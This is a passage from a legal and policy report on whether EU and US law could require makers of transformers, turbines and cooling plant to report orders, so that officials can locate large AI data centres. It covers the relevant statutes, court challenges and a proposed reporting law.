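2. The Commission invites the manufacturers to answer voluntarily. There must be a severe shortage or an imminent threat of one, and the Commission must be unable to get the information elsewhere.
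3. If the answers are missing or inadequate, the Commission adopts an implementing act that sets out the questions and explains why it needs them.
4. It sends each manufacturer an individual decision with a deadline of no more than 20 working days, which it can extend once.

Any attempt to use this law for AI-related orders would probably fail at the first step, because a crisis has to be "exceptional, unexpected and sudden". A transformer shortage that has built up over several years because of demand from data centres and utilities meets none of these criteria. A cyberattack that destroyed dozens of transformers would fit the definition much better.

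Even then, the Commission could ask about only three subjects: production capacity and stocks, expected output over the next three months, and disruptions or shortages in the supply chain. It could find out how many turbines a factory expected to finish in those three months, but not who had ordered them or which sites had later delivery slots, such as in 2031.

Manufacturers may also refuse to answer if doing so could significantly disrupt their operations, as long as they give their reasons. The recitals list the risk of liability under a non-disclosure agreement governed by the law of a non-EU country as one such reason, and many contracts with American AI companies would be governed by such law. The regulation sets fines of up to €100,000 for firms that accept a priority order and then fail to carry it out, but none for firms that withhold information.

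The milder "vigilance mode", which covers threats that could become an emergency within six months, might yield more information about orders. In that mode, national authorities monitor supply chains and may ask firms about demand as well as capacity. Firms do not have to answer, though, and the Commission receives only the authorities' findings. In both modes, officials may use the information they receive only for the purpose of the request, and the Commission must erase the answers to its own requests when it no longer needs them.

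### Reports from data-centre operators

Article 12 of the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report on their sites. That threshold is far below the size of a site that trains large AI models. The first reports to a European database were due by September 15, 2024, and later reports are due by May 15 each year. They give the site's name, location, owner and operator, installed computing power, and energy and water use. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

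Once the Spanish site in order E is running, its operator will report most of what a government could learn from the chiller maker. But the chiller maker knows about the site when it takes the order, while the operator's first report covers a year in which the site was already using power. The directive puts no duty on equipment suppliers, and operators do not have to say whether they train AI models. The Commission publishes only aggregated figures from the database and treats the data on each site as confidential.

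The database makes a reporting duty for suppliers somewhat harder to justify in the EU, as EIA's proposed survey does in the United States. However, supplier reports would arrive earlier and could reveal operators that had failed to register.

Other EU legislation could include a reporting duty, but the main candidates have different aims. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict digital components from high-risk suppliers in critical sectors such as energy. Finding AI sites requires knowing who buys a component, but the proposal is concerned with who makes it. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in April 2025, would be a better fit for a duty on suppliers. However, the Commission's stated aim was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and a reporting duty could conflict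 with that aim by adding paperwork for the firms that equip the sites.

The Commission must also evaluate the dual-use regulation between September 2026 and September 2028. It could use the evaluation to propose requiring reports on unlisted exports such as order F. Order E would remain outside the regulation unless the EU changed the regulation's basic purpose.

### How EU courts limit information requests

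#### The cement case

The leading judgment on Commission requests for information is the Court of Justice's *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). The Commission suspected several cement makers of anticompetitive conduct and began inspecting their offices in 2008. In 2011 it sent HeidelbergCement, a German company, a formal decision with a very long questionnaire. The questions covered transactions in 12 member states over ten years, according to an analysis by Competition Policy International (2016).

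HeidelbergCement lost in the General Court, the EU's lower court, in March 2014. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) explains that the court let the Commission decide what information was necessary, as long as it could reasonably expect the answers to help establish whether the violation had occurred. The Court of Justice overturned this ruling on March 10, 2016 and annulled the Commission's decision. By then, the Commission had already dropped the investigation for lack of conclusive evidence.

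The Court found the Commission's explanation "excessively succinct, vague and generic", as quoted in Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation*. The decision described the suspected violations only in broad terms, listed some products only as examples, and was ambiguous about which countries it meant. As a result, neither the company nor a court could judge whether the questions were necessary. The Court might have accepted such an explanation at the start of an investigation, but the Commission had been gathering evidence for more than two years and should have been able to say what it suspected.

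The judgment did not directly condemn the size of the questionnaire, although the companies had also objected to that. In a parallel case, *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*, Advocate General Wahl (2015) examined proportionality and self-incrimination as well as the statement of reasons. Later case law suggests that burden alone is a weak argument. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected Qualcomm's appeal against another long request, which the chip designer had received late in an investigation.

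The Commission must connect each kind of information it requests from equipment makers to a stated suspicion or purpose. Suppose it ordered turbine makers to list every customer and delivery site so that it could "understand the effects of AI on energy equipment markets". A court might well annul the order, especially if the Commission had already been studying the market for two years. The order would be much less likely to be annulled if it stated that the Commission suspected three named makers of dividing customers in Germany, Italy and Spain since 2024. The delivery sites would then be necessary, because they could show whether the makers were staying out of each other's territory.

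A sector inquiry falls between these examples. The Commission would have to describe how the market seemed to be failing and why the contracts would help explain it, but it would not need to name a suspected violation. It would have to give a more precise explanation with each further round of questions, which is another reason competition law is a poor basis for permanent reporting.

The ruling applies less strongly to a reporting duty set by EU or national legislation, because EU courts accept more general reasons for a law than for a decision addressed to one company. They would still ask whether the duty was proportionate and insist that suppliers could challenge a request in court. In a 2020 case about tax information from Luxembourg, the Court of Justice held that whoever holds the information must be able to contest an order to produce it, but that a state need not let the taxpayer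 concerned or other third parties contest the order directly. By analogy, a turbine maker could contest an order in court, but its AI customer might have to rely on the maker to do so.

#### The ruling on company owners

The second important case concerns who may see information a government has collected. A 2018 directive on money laundering required every member state to let anyone look up who ultimately owns or controls companies. An individual, WM, and a company, Sovim, challenged Luxembourg's public register, and a Luxembourg court referred the cases (C-37/20 and C-601/20) to the Court of Justice.

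On November 22, 2022, the Court struck down the requirement to give the general public access to the register. It accepted that fighting money laundering is an important aim and that public access can help. But the register let an unlimited number of people learn about an owner's wealth and investments, and anyone could copy and spread the data. The Court considered this a serious interference with the rights to private life and the protection of personal data under Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The previous law had required members of the public to show a legitimate interest. The Commission argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the Court did not consider that a good enough reason to open the register to everyone.

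The judgment left the authorities' own access intact, so it would do little to help equipment makers challenge a duty to report orders confidentially to BAFA or the Commission. Most reports would also describe companies and machines, and the Court has held that a company can claim the Charter's protection of personal data only insofar as its official name identifies a person, as a small family contractor's might.

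A public register of orders would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. If it named a buyer's owners or project managers, those people could rely on the 2022 ruling almost directly. If it named only companies, suppliers would have to argue that it exposed their trade secrets or helped saboteurs find important sites. A government could avoid most of these disputes by leaving individuals out of the form, naming in the law the authorities that may read the reports, and requiring anyone else, such as a researcher or a journalist, to show a legitimate interest.

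## Grounds on which US courts could refuse to enforce a reporting order

The EU's Court of Justice annulled the cement questionnaire because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. American judges also examine an agency's reasons, but a supplier resisting a US reporting order would usually begin by arguing that Congress never authorized it. No court seems to have decided such a case about reporting electrical equipment purchases. The best evidence of how a court would rule comes from recent disputes over financial reports, in which the government also required private firms to report mostly lawful business.

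### How a case would begin

If a transformer maker refuses to comply with a subpoena, the agency has to ask a federal district court to enforce it. The judge normally decides without a trial and can enforce the demand, narrow it, add conditions to protect trade secrets, or refuse. If the company sues first, courts usually dismiss the suit because the company can raise the same objections at the enforcement hearing. A supplier has a stronger case for suing early under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which makes willful refusal a crime. It could argue that it should not have to risk prosecution to find out whether a demand is lawful.

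A rule or a mandatory survey is easier to challenge in advance. A firm can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act before it owes any penalty, and a trade association can sue on behalf of its members. Suing first also gives challengers some choice of court. Opponents of federal reporting duties have often chosen Texas, as the cryptocurrency miners did.

Challengers need a preliminary injunction to stop the reports while the case continues. They must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favour them. A small money transfer shop in San Diego met this test in the Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026). The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, had ordered such businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions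 above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. The shop usually has one person on duty and estimated that the reports would take at least 14 hours a day.

A turbine maker could not plausibly claim that filing a quarterly list of orders would put it out of business, and one of the three judges thought that even the shop's evidence of harm needed more scrutiny. The turbine maker would do better to argue, as the miners did, that it could not recover its compliance costs.

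#### What a court could order

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. An injunction should be no broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If one of 20 transformer makers won an injunction against a survey, the other 19 would ordinarily still have to answer it.

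The Court's limit on injunctions still allows broad relief. Class actions remain available, and an injunction for a trade association might cover all its members. In the border case, the injunction protected every affected business in the Southern District of California, and the Ninth Circuit left that scope in place. While the case continued, FinCEN replaced the order twice, raising the threshold to $1,000, adding parts of Arizona and New Mexico, and exempting the businesses that an injunction protected. An agency that loses in one district can therefore keep collecting reports in others.

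The Court also left open whether judges may still vacate a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act. Vacatur cancels the rule itself, so it helps firms that never sued. The tax law blog post *DC District Court Vacates IRS Notice* (JAT, 2026) quotes a judge in Washington, DC, who vacated a tax notice in full because the plaintiffs' injuries came from the notice's treatment of other people. An AI developer that objected to its suppliers' reports would be in much the same position. It would have no reporting duty of its own, so only cancelling the suppliers' duty would help it.

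### Whether Congress authorized the order

Courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but judges decide the limits of that discretion and whether the agency used it sensibly.

*Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, shows how much this can matter to a reporting rule. The Bank Secrecy Act lets the Treasury require reports of "any suspicious transaction". Since 2016, Treasury's FinCEN had used a separate power to issue temporary orders requiring title insurers in certain cities to report some home purchases that companies made without a mortgage. In 2024, FinCEN adopted a permanent, nationwide rule covering nearly all mortgage-free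 transfers of homes to companies or trusts. It expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year, at a first-year cost of $428 million to $690 million.

FinCEN justified the rule partly by noting that 42% of the transfers reported under the temporary orders involved someone whom a financial institution had already flagged for suspicious activity. The judge rejected this argument and vacated the rule. He said that the figure came from places FinCEN had selected for monitoring, and that a whole class of purchases does not become suspicious just because criminals make some of them.

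A federal court in Florida had upheld the same rule a month earlier. The government appealed the Texas decision in May, according to Texas Scorecard's *Court Strikes Down Federal Rule Mandating Spying on Non-Financed Home Transfers*, and the companies that lost in Florida also appealed. The two judges evidently read the same reporting power in opposite ways, which makes the choice of court more important.

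#### Section 705 after Loper Bright

BIS would have a better statute than FinCEN had, because section 705 does not limit reports to suspicious transactions and lets the President decide what is "necessary or appropriate". In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recognized that Congress often uses words such as "appropriate" to leave an agency some flexibility. A judge could therefore read section 705 without deference and still conclude that Congress left this choice to the President.

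The supplier would reply that those words also set a limit. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas cited a 2023 appeals ruling that "necessary and appropriate" restricted an agency's power under a fisheries law. In that case the Commerce Department had required charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry GPS trackers, and the appeals court held that the law did not authorize this. The supplier could compare that requirement to a permanent record of every large transformer sale. It would add that the reports must help administer the Defense Production Act, and that BIS cannot meet this condition by saying the information might be useful one day.

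BIS has the better argument if it orders a survey, because the statute expressly covers industry studies. If it imposes a permanent reporting duty, the outcome would depend largely on whether officials used the reports to run priority ratings or only to track AI development.

#### The major questions doctrine

A supplier might also argue, under the major questions doctrine, that the order needs clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court was sceptical because the Environmental Protection Agency had claimed a sweeping power under a rarely used part of an old statute, after Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar program.

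A permanent AI monitoring system might look similar. Section 705 dates from 1950, and BIS has used it mostly for surveys. The supplier could cite Ball and Frazier's narrow reading of that power and point out that Congress is still considering a bill to make data-centre operators report. LawAI thought a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing advanced AI would probably require substantial new legislation.

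The agency's best answer to a challenge under the major questions doctrine is that reporting a sale does not stop anyone from making it. The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to much bigger measures, such as the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine-or-test rule for 84 million workers. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take 5,000 hours a year, which is trivial by comparison, and reports on transformer orders should not take vastly more.

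The agency should win a challenge under the major questions doctrine if it only collects reports. The supplier's stronger argument is that the order is politically significant, but a paperwork duty on a few dozen manufacturers is a weak example of that. The risk would grow if the government used the reports to decide who may build an AI site, because the supplier could then describe them as the first stage of a licensing system. Any prediction is less certain because the justices disagreed about the doctrine in *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

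### Limits on demands for business records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and courts apply a lenient version of it to demands for business records. An agency does not need probable cause to believe that a company has broken the law. A corporation also cannot refuse to produce records because they might incriminate it, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946).

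The leading case on compulsory reports is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain trade practices, and an appeals court had told them to report on their compliance within 90 days. When the commission later demanded more detailed reports, the companies refused and accused it of a fishing expedition. The Court upheld the demand. It set a three-part test, which courts still use:

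1. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority.
2. The demand must not be too indefinite.
3. The information must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

The first part of the test repeats the question of statutory authority, which is why that ground matters most. A demand for "all AI-related equipment orders" would be open to challenge under the second part, because a transformer maker cannot tell which orders those are. A demand for every order above 50 megavolt-amperes since January 2024 would be clear enough. Under the third part, a court would ask whether each item served the agency's stated purpose. The buyer and delivery date are plainly relevant to a study of the transformer shortage, but the name of the company that will run the computers is harder to justify.

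A court can also narrow a demand that would seriously disrupt a company's normal operations. Large manufacturers rarely win on this ground, since they can usually afford to comply.

#### Reports about customers

Reports on equipment orders would be about the supplier's customers, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is therefore the government's most useful precedent. The Treasury required banks to report domestic cash transactions above $10,000, including the customer's name, address and occupation. The Supreme Court held that this did not unreasonably burden the banks, because the information was limited and Congress had a tenable reason to think that people used such transactions improperly.

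Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions. The border order extended the reports by lowering the threshold to $200. In *Texas Association of Money Services*, a federal judge found that the order was probably an unreasonable search and compared it to a "blunderbuss". The Ninth Circuit decided its case on other grounds.

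The San Diego shop's owner estimated that the $200 threshold covered at least 99% of the shop's transactions. A 100 MVA threshold for transformers would be far more selective and would reveal much less about anyone's private life. An AI developer would have even less protection than its supplier, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over records that belong to the bank. The Court has since protected mobile phone location records, but mainly because they reveal an individual's movements.

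#### A chance to object first

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) added another requirement. Los Angeles made hotels keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision maker review the demand before complying. An owner must be able to ask for a hearing without first committing an offence, though a hearing need not take place each time.

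A section 705 subpoena fits this requirement for court review before penalties well, because the agency has to go to a judge to enforce it. A survey fits less well, since a firm that ignores the deadline might face prosecution. BIS could fix this by promising not to seek penalties until a court has ruled on a firm's timely objections.

A standing duty to report is harder to reconcile with *Patel*, because the reports fall due automatically, without a judge reviewing each one. In 2019 a federal judge in New York relied on *Patel* to block a city law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly data on nearly all their hosts. That ruling is the closest match to a duty to name every large transformer buyer. But it does not bind other courts, and it gave less weight to *California Bankers* than the government would like. Transformer sales also involve far fewer customers, who are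 nearly always companies. A court would probably accept a standing duty if suppliers could challenge it before the first deadline.

### The Corporate Transparency Act litigation

The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, is the best recent test of a mass reporting duty on domestic firms. It requires companies to tell the Treasury who controls them or owns at least 25% of them, and to report changes within 30 days. Banks, larger operating companies and many other businesses are exempt.

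Small businesses sued in several states. A federal judge in Alabama held that Congress had no power to pass the Act, because it regulated the formation of companies rather than any commercial activity. In December 2024 a Texas judge issued an injunction blocking the Act nationwide. On December 26 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, let that injunction take effect, but the Supreme Court suspended it on January 23, 2025, according to Texas Top Cop Shop's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (2026). A Michigan judge later held that the Act violated the Fourth Amendment.

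In the main appeals ruling, *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, a three-judge Eleventh Circuit panel sided with the government and reversed the Alabama decision on December 16, 2025. The panel held that a law against anonymous ownership regulates economic activity because companies exist to do business. It also held that Congress could reasonably conclude that anonymous companies, taken together, substantially affected interstate commerce. A law on transformer sales would pass this test even more easily because it would regulate the sales themselves.

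On the Fourth Amendment, the Eleventh Circuit relied on *California Bankers* and the *Morton Salt* test, and gave weight to three features of the Act. The reporting duty applied to every company that met the definition, so officials had no discretion to single anyone out. The reports contained a limited set of facts. The Act also restricted which agencies could see the reports and required regular audits of how the Treasury used them.

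An equipment rule could copy the first two features. Section 705 offers weaker protection on the third, since the President can lift its confidentiality rule by making a national-defense determination. But the ruling shows that a duty with no end date can satisfy the Fourth Amendment, because the judges accepted that companies must update their ownership reports for as long as they exist.

The ruling has two limits as a precedent for equipment reports. The plaintiffs challenged the whole Act, which required them to show that it was invalid in practically all cases, so a single company with unusual facts might have a better chance. More importantly, nobody could dispute that Congress had authorized the reports, because the Act specified who had to file and what the reports had to contain. BIS would have no such statutory text for transformer orders. The government's victory therefore supports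 a new reporting law much more than a new use of section 705.

The reporting duty survived in court, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The Treasury also said it would delete the data they had already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small* (2026). Foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report. West Virginia and 24 other states had urged the Supreme Court to hear the Alabama plaintiffs' appeal, but the Court declined that appeal and another challenge on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but it is not binding on the rest of the country.

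### Compelled speech

The Alabama plaintiffs also mentioned the First Amendment but made no argument about it on appeal, so the Eleventh Circuit did not consider whether ownership reports are compelled speech. A transformer maker could raise this objection to a reporting order, since the First Amendment can protect people from having to speak.

A confidential factual report is one of the easiest kinds of compelled speech to defend. When a government makes a company publish a statement, customers may mistake it for the company's own opinion, or the company may have to advertise a view it rejects. Neither happens when a manufacturer tells BIS that it sold three transformers to a site in Ohio. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the commission was the only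 audience.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report pricing information to a state agency. The court treated the reports as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than political speech. Oregon publishes much of what it receives, so a confidential report on equipment orders should be easier to defend.

Keeping reports confidential does not always protect a reporting requirement from being struck down. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names secret. The Court was protecting people's freedom to support causes without fear of reprisal, and buying a transformer does not express support for a cause. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies write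 assessments of how their products might harm children. The companies would have given these assessments only to the state, but writing them would have required the companies to form and express opinions on a controversial subject.

An agency should therefore ask suppliers for facts they already have. Questions about the buyer, address, rating and delivery date are safe. A question about intended use is probably safe too if a supplier may answer "unknown". Requiring the supplier to assess whether its customer will train a dangerous model would be much riskier, and the answer would be of little use.

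### Procedure and reasons

Procedural objections come last because an agency can usually correct the mistake and start again. Challengers still often win on them. A court can rule on them without deciding any difficult statutory or constitutional question, as the Texas judge did when he stopped the cryptocurrency survey.

#### Rule or order?

The border case depended mainly on whether FinCEN had issued an order or a rule. Congress had let the Treasury require reports by "order", and FinCEN argued that anything it issued under that provision was an order. The Ninth Circuit looked at the substance and decided that this one was probably a rule, because it applied to a whole category of businesses without naming any of them, relied on general facts about the border, and set policy instead of resolving a dispute with a particular company. FinCEN should therefore have published a proposal and taken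 comments.

The government had cited an older case in which officials ordered 38 companies to supply information for an investigation of stockyard agencies' rates in Louisiana. The Ninth Circuit accepted that such a demand is different because it goes to specific companies for a particular reason. This distinction helps an agency that wants to question a limited number of transformer makers.

The Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from the ordinary rulemaking procedure, but an agency must still publish them, allow at least 30 days for comments and respond to the comments in writing. The agency may postpone these steps only for a temporary measure in urgent circumstances. If BIS imposed a permanent duty on every equipment maker and called it an order, a court would probably treat it as a regulation subject to these requirements. BIS would also need OMB clearance to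 collect information from ten or more firms, whether by order or by regulation.

#### Arbitrary decisions

An agency must show that it considered the problem, even if it followed the right steps. The border order failed this test too, because FinCEN had apparently ignored what the reports would cost businesses. In court, the government relied on an internal memorandum dated "March XX", which still contained tracked changes and had no record of approval. The government's lawyer could not tell the judge what the "XX" meant. The Ninth Circuit agreed that nothing showed FinCEN had considered the memorandum before it acted.

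BIS could avoid this problem by estimating the cost before issuing a rule and publishing the estimate. It should also name in the rule every statutory power it intends to rely on, because courts generally judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. As a fallback in *Flowers*, FinCEN's lawyers cited a second provision that the agency had mentioned only in a footnote. The judge rejected that argument on the merits, so he did not have to decide whether FinCEN had raised it too late.

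The stated reason must also be the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. A supplier could cite that decision if BIS used the transformer shortage as a pretext for mapping AI sites. An agency may have more than one purpose, but BIS would be safer disclosing each purpose and showing that it is lawful.

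### Two orders compared

Suppose Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act and BIS is considering two ways to learn about transformer orders. The first is a one-time survey of 20 named manufacturers about their capacity, backlogs and large orders over the past two years. The second is a permanent rule that requires every manufacturer and importer to name the buyer whenever an order exceeds a capacity threshold.

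| Ground | One-time survey of 20 makers | Permanent duty to name every large buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory authority | Strong, because section 705 covers industry studies | Uncertain, and depends on a continuing use under the Act |
| Major questions | Very unlikely to apply | Unlikely for reports alone, more likely if they control who may build |
| Fourth Amendment | Passes *Morton Salt* if the questions are specific | *California Bankers* helps, but *Patel* requires a chance to object |
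| Compelled speech | Weak objection | Weak objection if the report is factual and confidential |
| Procedure | OMB clearance, and a reason for choosing these firms | OMB clearance, public comments, a cost estimate and honest reasons |
| If the agency loses | Perhaps one firm escapes, or one question goes | A court may vacate the whole rule |

A court would probably uphold the survey, so a manufacturer's best tactic would be to challenge individual questions. It might concede that BIS can ask how many transformers it will deliver in 2028 but dispute whether BIS needs to know which AI company will use each one. A judge who agreed could strike that question and enforce the rest, so BIS would still learn the buyers, ratings and delivery dates. BIS could also make the survey easier to defend by including the largest manufacturers and explaining how it chose the others.

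The permanent reporting duty has close to an even chance of surviving in court if BIS justifies it by the transformer shortage and uses the reports to manage that shortage. Its chances are worse if BIS says the purpose is to monitor AI. Constitutional objections are unlikely to decide the case either way. The supplier's main argument, probably before a judge in Texas, would be that Congress authorized studies in section 705, not a permanent register of customers.

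Timing would also favour the survey. Manufacturers could answer it within a month or two, and BIS might have most of the data before any court gave a final ruling. A judge might still order BIS to set the answers aside or destroy them, but only if someone sued quickly. A permanent rule could be challenged for years. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, a company can generally challenge a federal rule within six years of first being harmed by it, so a transformer importer that started business in 2032 could sue over a rule that everyone else had long accepted.

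## What a purpose-written reporting law would contain

A supplier's best defence against a permanent reporting duty is that Congress never authorized one. Congress could remove that defence by writing the duty into a statute. In 1988 it wrote such a duty into law for sellers of machines that press powder into pills (tableting machines) or fill capsules (encapsulating machines). Drug and vitamin makers use these machines lawfully, but counterfeiters use them to make fake pills.

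### How sellers report pill presses

Under the Controlled Substances Act, any distribution, import or export of one of these machines triggers a report to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). There is no minimum size or price, and the seller need not suspect the buyer of anything. DEA's *Notification of Reports for Regulated Machine Import/Export/Domestic Transfer* (2026) sets out most of the procedure for a domestic sale:

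1. The seller identifies the buyer, who has a duty to present proof of identity. An individual or a cash buyer must provide at least a signature, a driver's licence and one other form of identification.
2. The seller reports the sale orally to the local DEA office. It must do this when the buyer places the order, according to DEA's *Supporting Statement for Regulated Transactions in Tableting/Encapsulating Machines*.
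3. Within 15 calendar days of shipping the machine, the seller files DEA Form 452 online, with names, addresses and contact details.
4. The seller keeps a record of the sale, which DEA staff can inspect and copy.

For an import or export, the company files the form at least 15 days before the machine is due at the port. An importer that resells the machine must report that sale too.

A seller that negligently fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation. A knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison. The government may also seize goods, according to the customs broker Deringer's *DEA Regulated Machines Disclaimer* (2026) for importers. In January 2024 eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle federal claims that it had ignored the identification, record-keeping and reporting rules for pill presses sold on its website.

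There is better evidence of how much work the rules require than of whether they are effective. DEA told OMB that it expected 274 firms to file 25,101 reports a year, each taking about 20 minutes. It had expected only 3,827 when OMB approved the form in 2020, and it attributed the increase to normal business growth. One full-time specialist and half of an analyst's time handle the reports for the government, which leaves at most about seven minutes per report. DEA described the reports as "important, timely intelligence" but did not say how many investigations they had started. It seized more than 60 million fake fentanyl pills in 2024, so counterfeiters can still get presses, though nobody knows how many more they would have without the rules.

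An equipment law would give officials fewer reports to read. GE Vernova's customers ordered 113 gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026, few enough that an agency could examine each order properly.

### The clauses

The figures below are illustrative.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Covered equipment | Transformers of at least 50 MVA that connect to lines of 69 kilovolts or more, and switchgear for those lines. Gas turbines for any site that will have at least 25 megawatts of them. Cooling plant for any site that will need to remove at least 25 megawatts of heat. |
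| Who reports | Any company that makes, imports, sells or leases covered equipment in the United States, or exports it. Buyers report equipment that they import themselves or install from stock. |
| End user | Any company that will own the site, operate its computers or have the right to use at least 25% of its computing capacity. The buyer must name these companies to the seller in writing. |
| Timing | A quarterly list of new, changed and cancelled orders and paid reservations, and a final report within 30 days of installation. |
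| Permitted uses | Locating large computing sites, checking operators' own reports, planning electricity supply and enforcing export controls. |
| Confidentiality | Only agencies that the law names may see a company's reports. They log each access, and an inspector general audits the logs every year. |
| Penalties | Up to 1% of the order's value for a missing or false report, after a warning and a chance to object in court. |
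| Expiry | Seven years after enactment, unless Congress renews the law. |

#### Equipment and end users

Naming the equipment in the statute would settle whether a chiller maker is engaged in "energy supply" under the 1974 energy act, or whether its products matter to national defense. The clause naming the equipment does not mention AI, because a seller knows a transformer's rating but often cannot tell what the buyer's computers will be used for. Similarly, under the pill press rules, the seller reports every machine and DEA decides which buyers deserve attention.

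The threshold for turbines has to apply to the total capacity of a site. The 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis data centre averaged about 12 megawatts each, so a 25-megawatt minimum per machine would have missed the typical one. The buyer's written statement would give the planned total for the site, which would also stop a buyer from avoiding the rule by splitting its order among several makers. The law would also cover leases, because xAI rented turbines instead of buying them all.

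The agency should be able to lower the thresholds and to add other equipment, such as fuel cells, if AI companies switch to it. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal AI bill, would let officials only raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model. That makes sense for a measure of computing, but a threshold in megawatts may need to fall as chips become more efficient.

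It is unclear whether section 705 of the Defense Production Act could make a transformer maker find out who will run the computers. The end-user clause would require the buyer to declare this, much as the pill press rules require the buyer to provide proof of identity. The seller would pass on the declaration and be liable only if it knew the declaration was false, so it would not have to judge its customer's plans. The pill press rules, however, identify only the other party to the sale, who in construction is often a contractor. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle runs the computing and OpenAI uses it. A form with one line for "customer" might name only Crusoe.

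These clauses would cover orders A to D. For order C, the importer or the Texas buyer would report if the Korean manufacturer could not be compelled to. Orders E and F would need European legislation. The EU could use its trade powers to require reports on exports such as order F, as it did for the dual-use regulation. For order E, it would probably rely on its power to harmonize the internal market. It would then have to show that the law improved how that market works, and the aim of finding AI sites would not be enough by itself to show this.

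#### Timing

DEA requires a call when a buyer orders a pill press because the press can be making pills within days. A turbine may take five years to arrive, so a quarterly report would be early enough. The written report still has to come at the order stage, because if Congress copied DEA's deadline of 15 days after shipment, the form could arrive even later than an export filing. The installation report deals with equipment that ends up somewhere other than the contract address, as Siemens' turbines did in Crimea.

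Because Congress itself would impose the duty, a supplier could rarely use a missing OMB control number as an excuse for not reporting.

#### Uses and confidentiality

A new law could state its real purpose, so suppliers could not call the transformer shortage a pretext. It could also let BIS, the Energy Department and the office responsible for AI safety see the same reports, which the census law forbids.

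The pill press rules are a poor model for confidentiality because sellers can only mark information as confidential business information and object before DEA releases it under the Freedom of Information Act. Given the risk of sabotage, the law should exempt individual reports from public release and omit the President's power in section 705 to lift confidentiality. The law's access logs and audits would resemble safeguards that helped the Corporate Transparency Act survive its Fourth Amendment challenge. Suppliers would also need immunity from lawsuits by customers whose non-disclosure agreements they break by reporting.

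#### Penalties and expiry

A 1% penalty on a $30 million transformer order would be $300,000. Unlike the penalties under section 705 or the FTC Act, that is enough to make failing to report more expensive than reporting. It is also far below the IEEPA maximum, which would be excessive for a late form. Giving suppliers a chance to object before penalties begin would address the Supreme Court's concern in the Los Angeles hotel case.

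The law would have a fixed seven-year term, so the agency would not depend on the kind of short extensions that keep section 705 in force, and reporting could continue after factories caught up with demand. The term would be longer than the five-year extension in H.R. 7688 because turbines ordered in the law's first year might not arrive until its fifth or sixth. A shorter law could expire before officials learned whether the early reports had led them to real sites.

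### The federal AI bills of late 2026

None of the three main AI bills before Congress appears to contain such a duty, for suppliers of power and cooling equipment or for computing sites themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act draft, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The duties the paper describes fall on companies that develop AI.

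The July version of the FRONTIER Act would regulate AI developers, which is very different from requiring suppliers to report orders. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure BIS proposed in 2024. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years would have to register with the government, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new company that had ordered 500 megawatts of turbines but had not begun training would have no duties. An agency with supplier reports could still use the register to look for registered developers among the end users.

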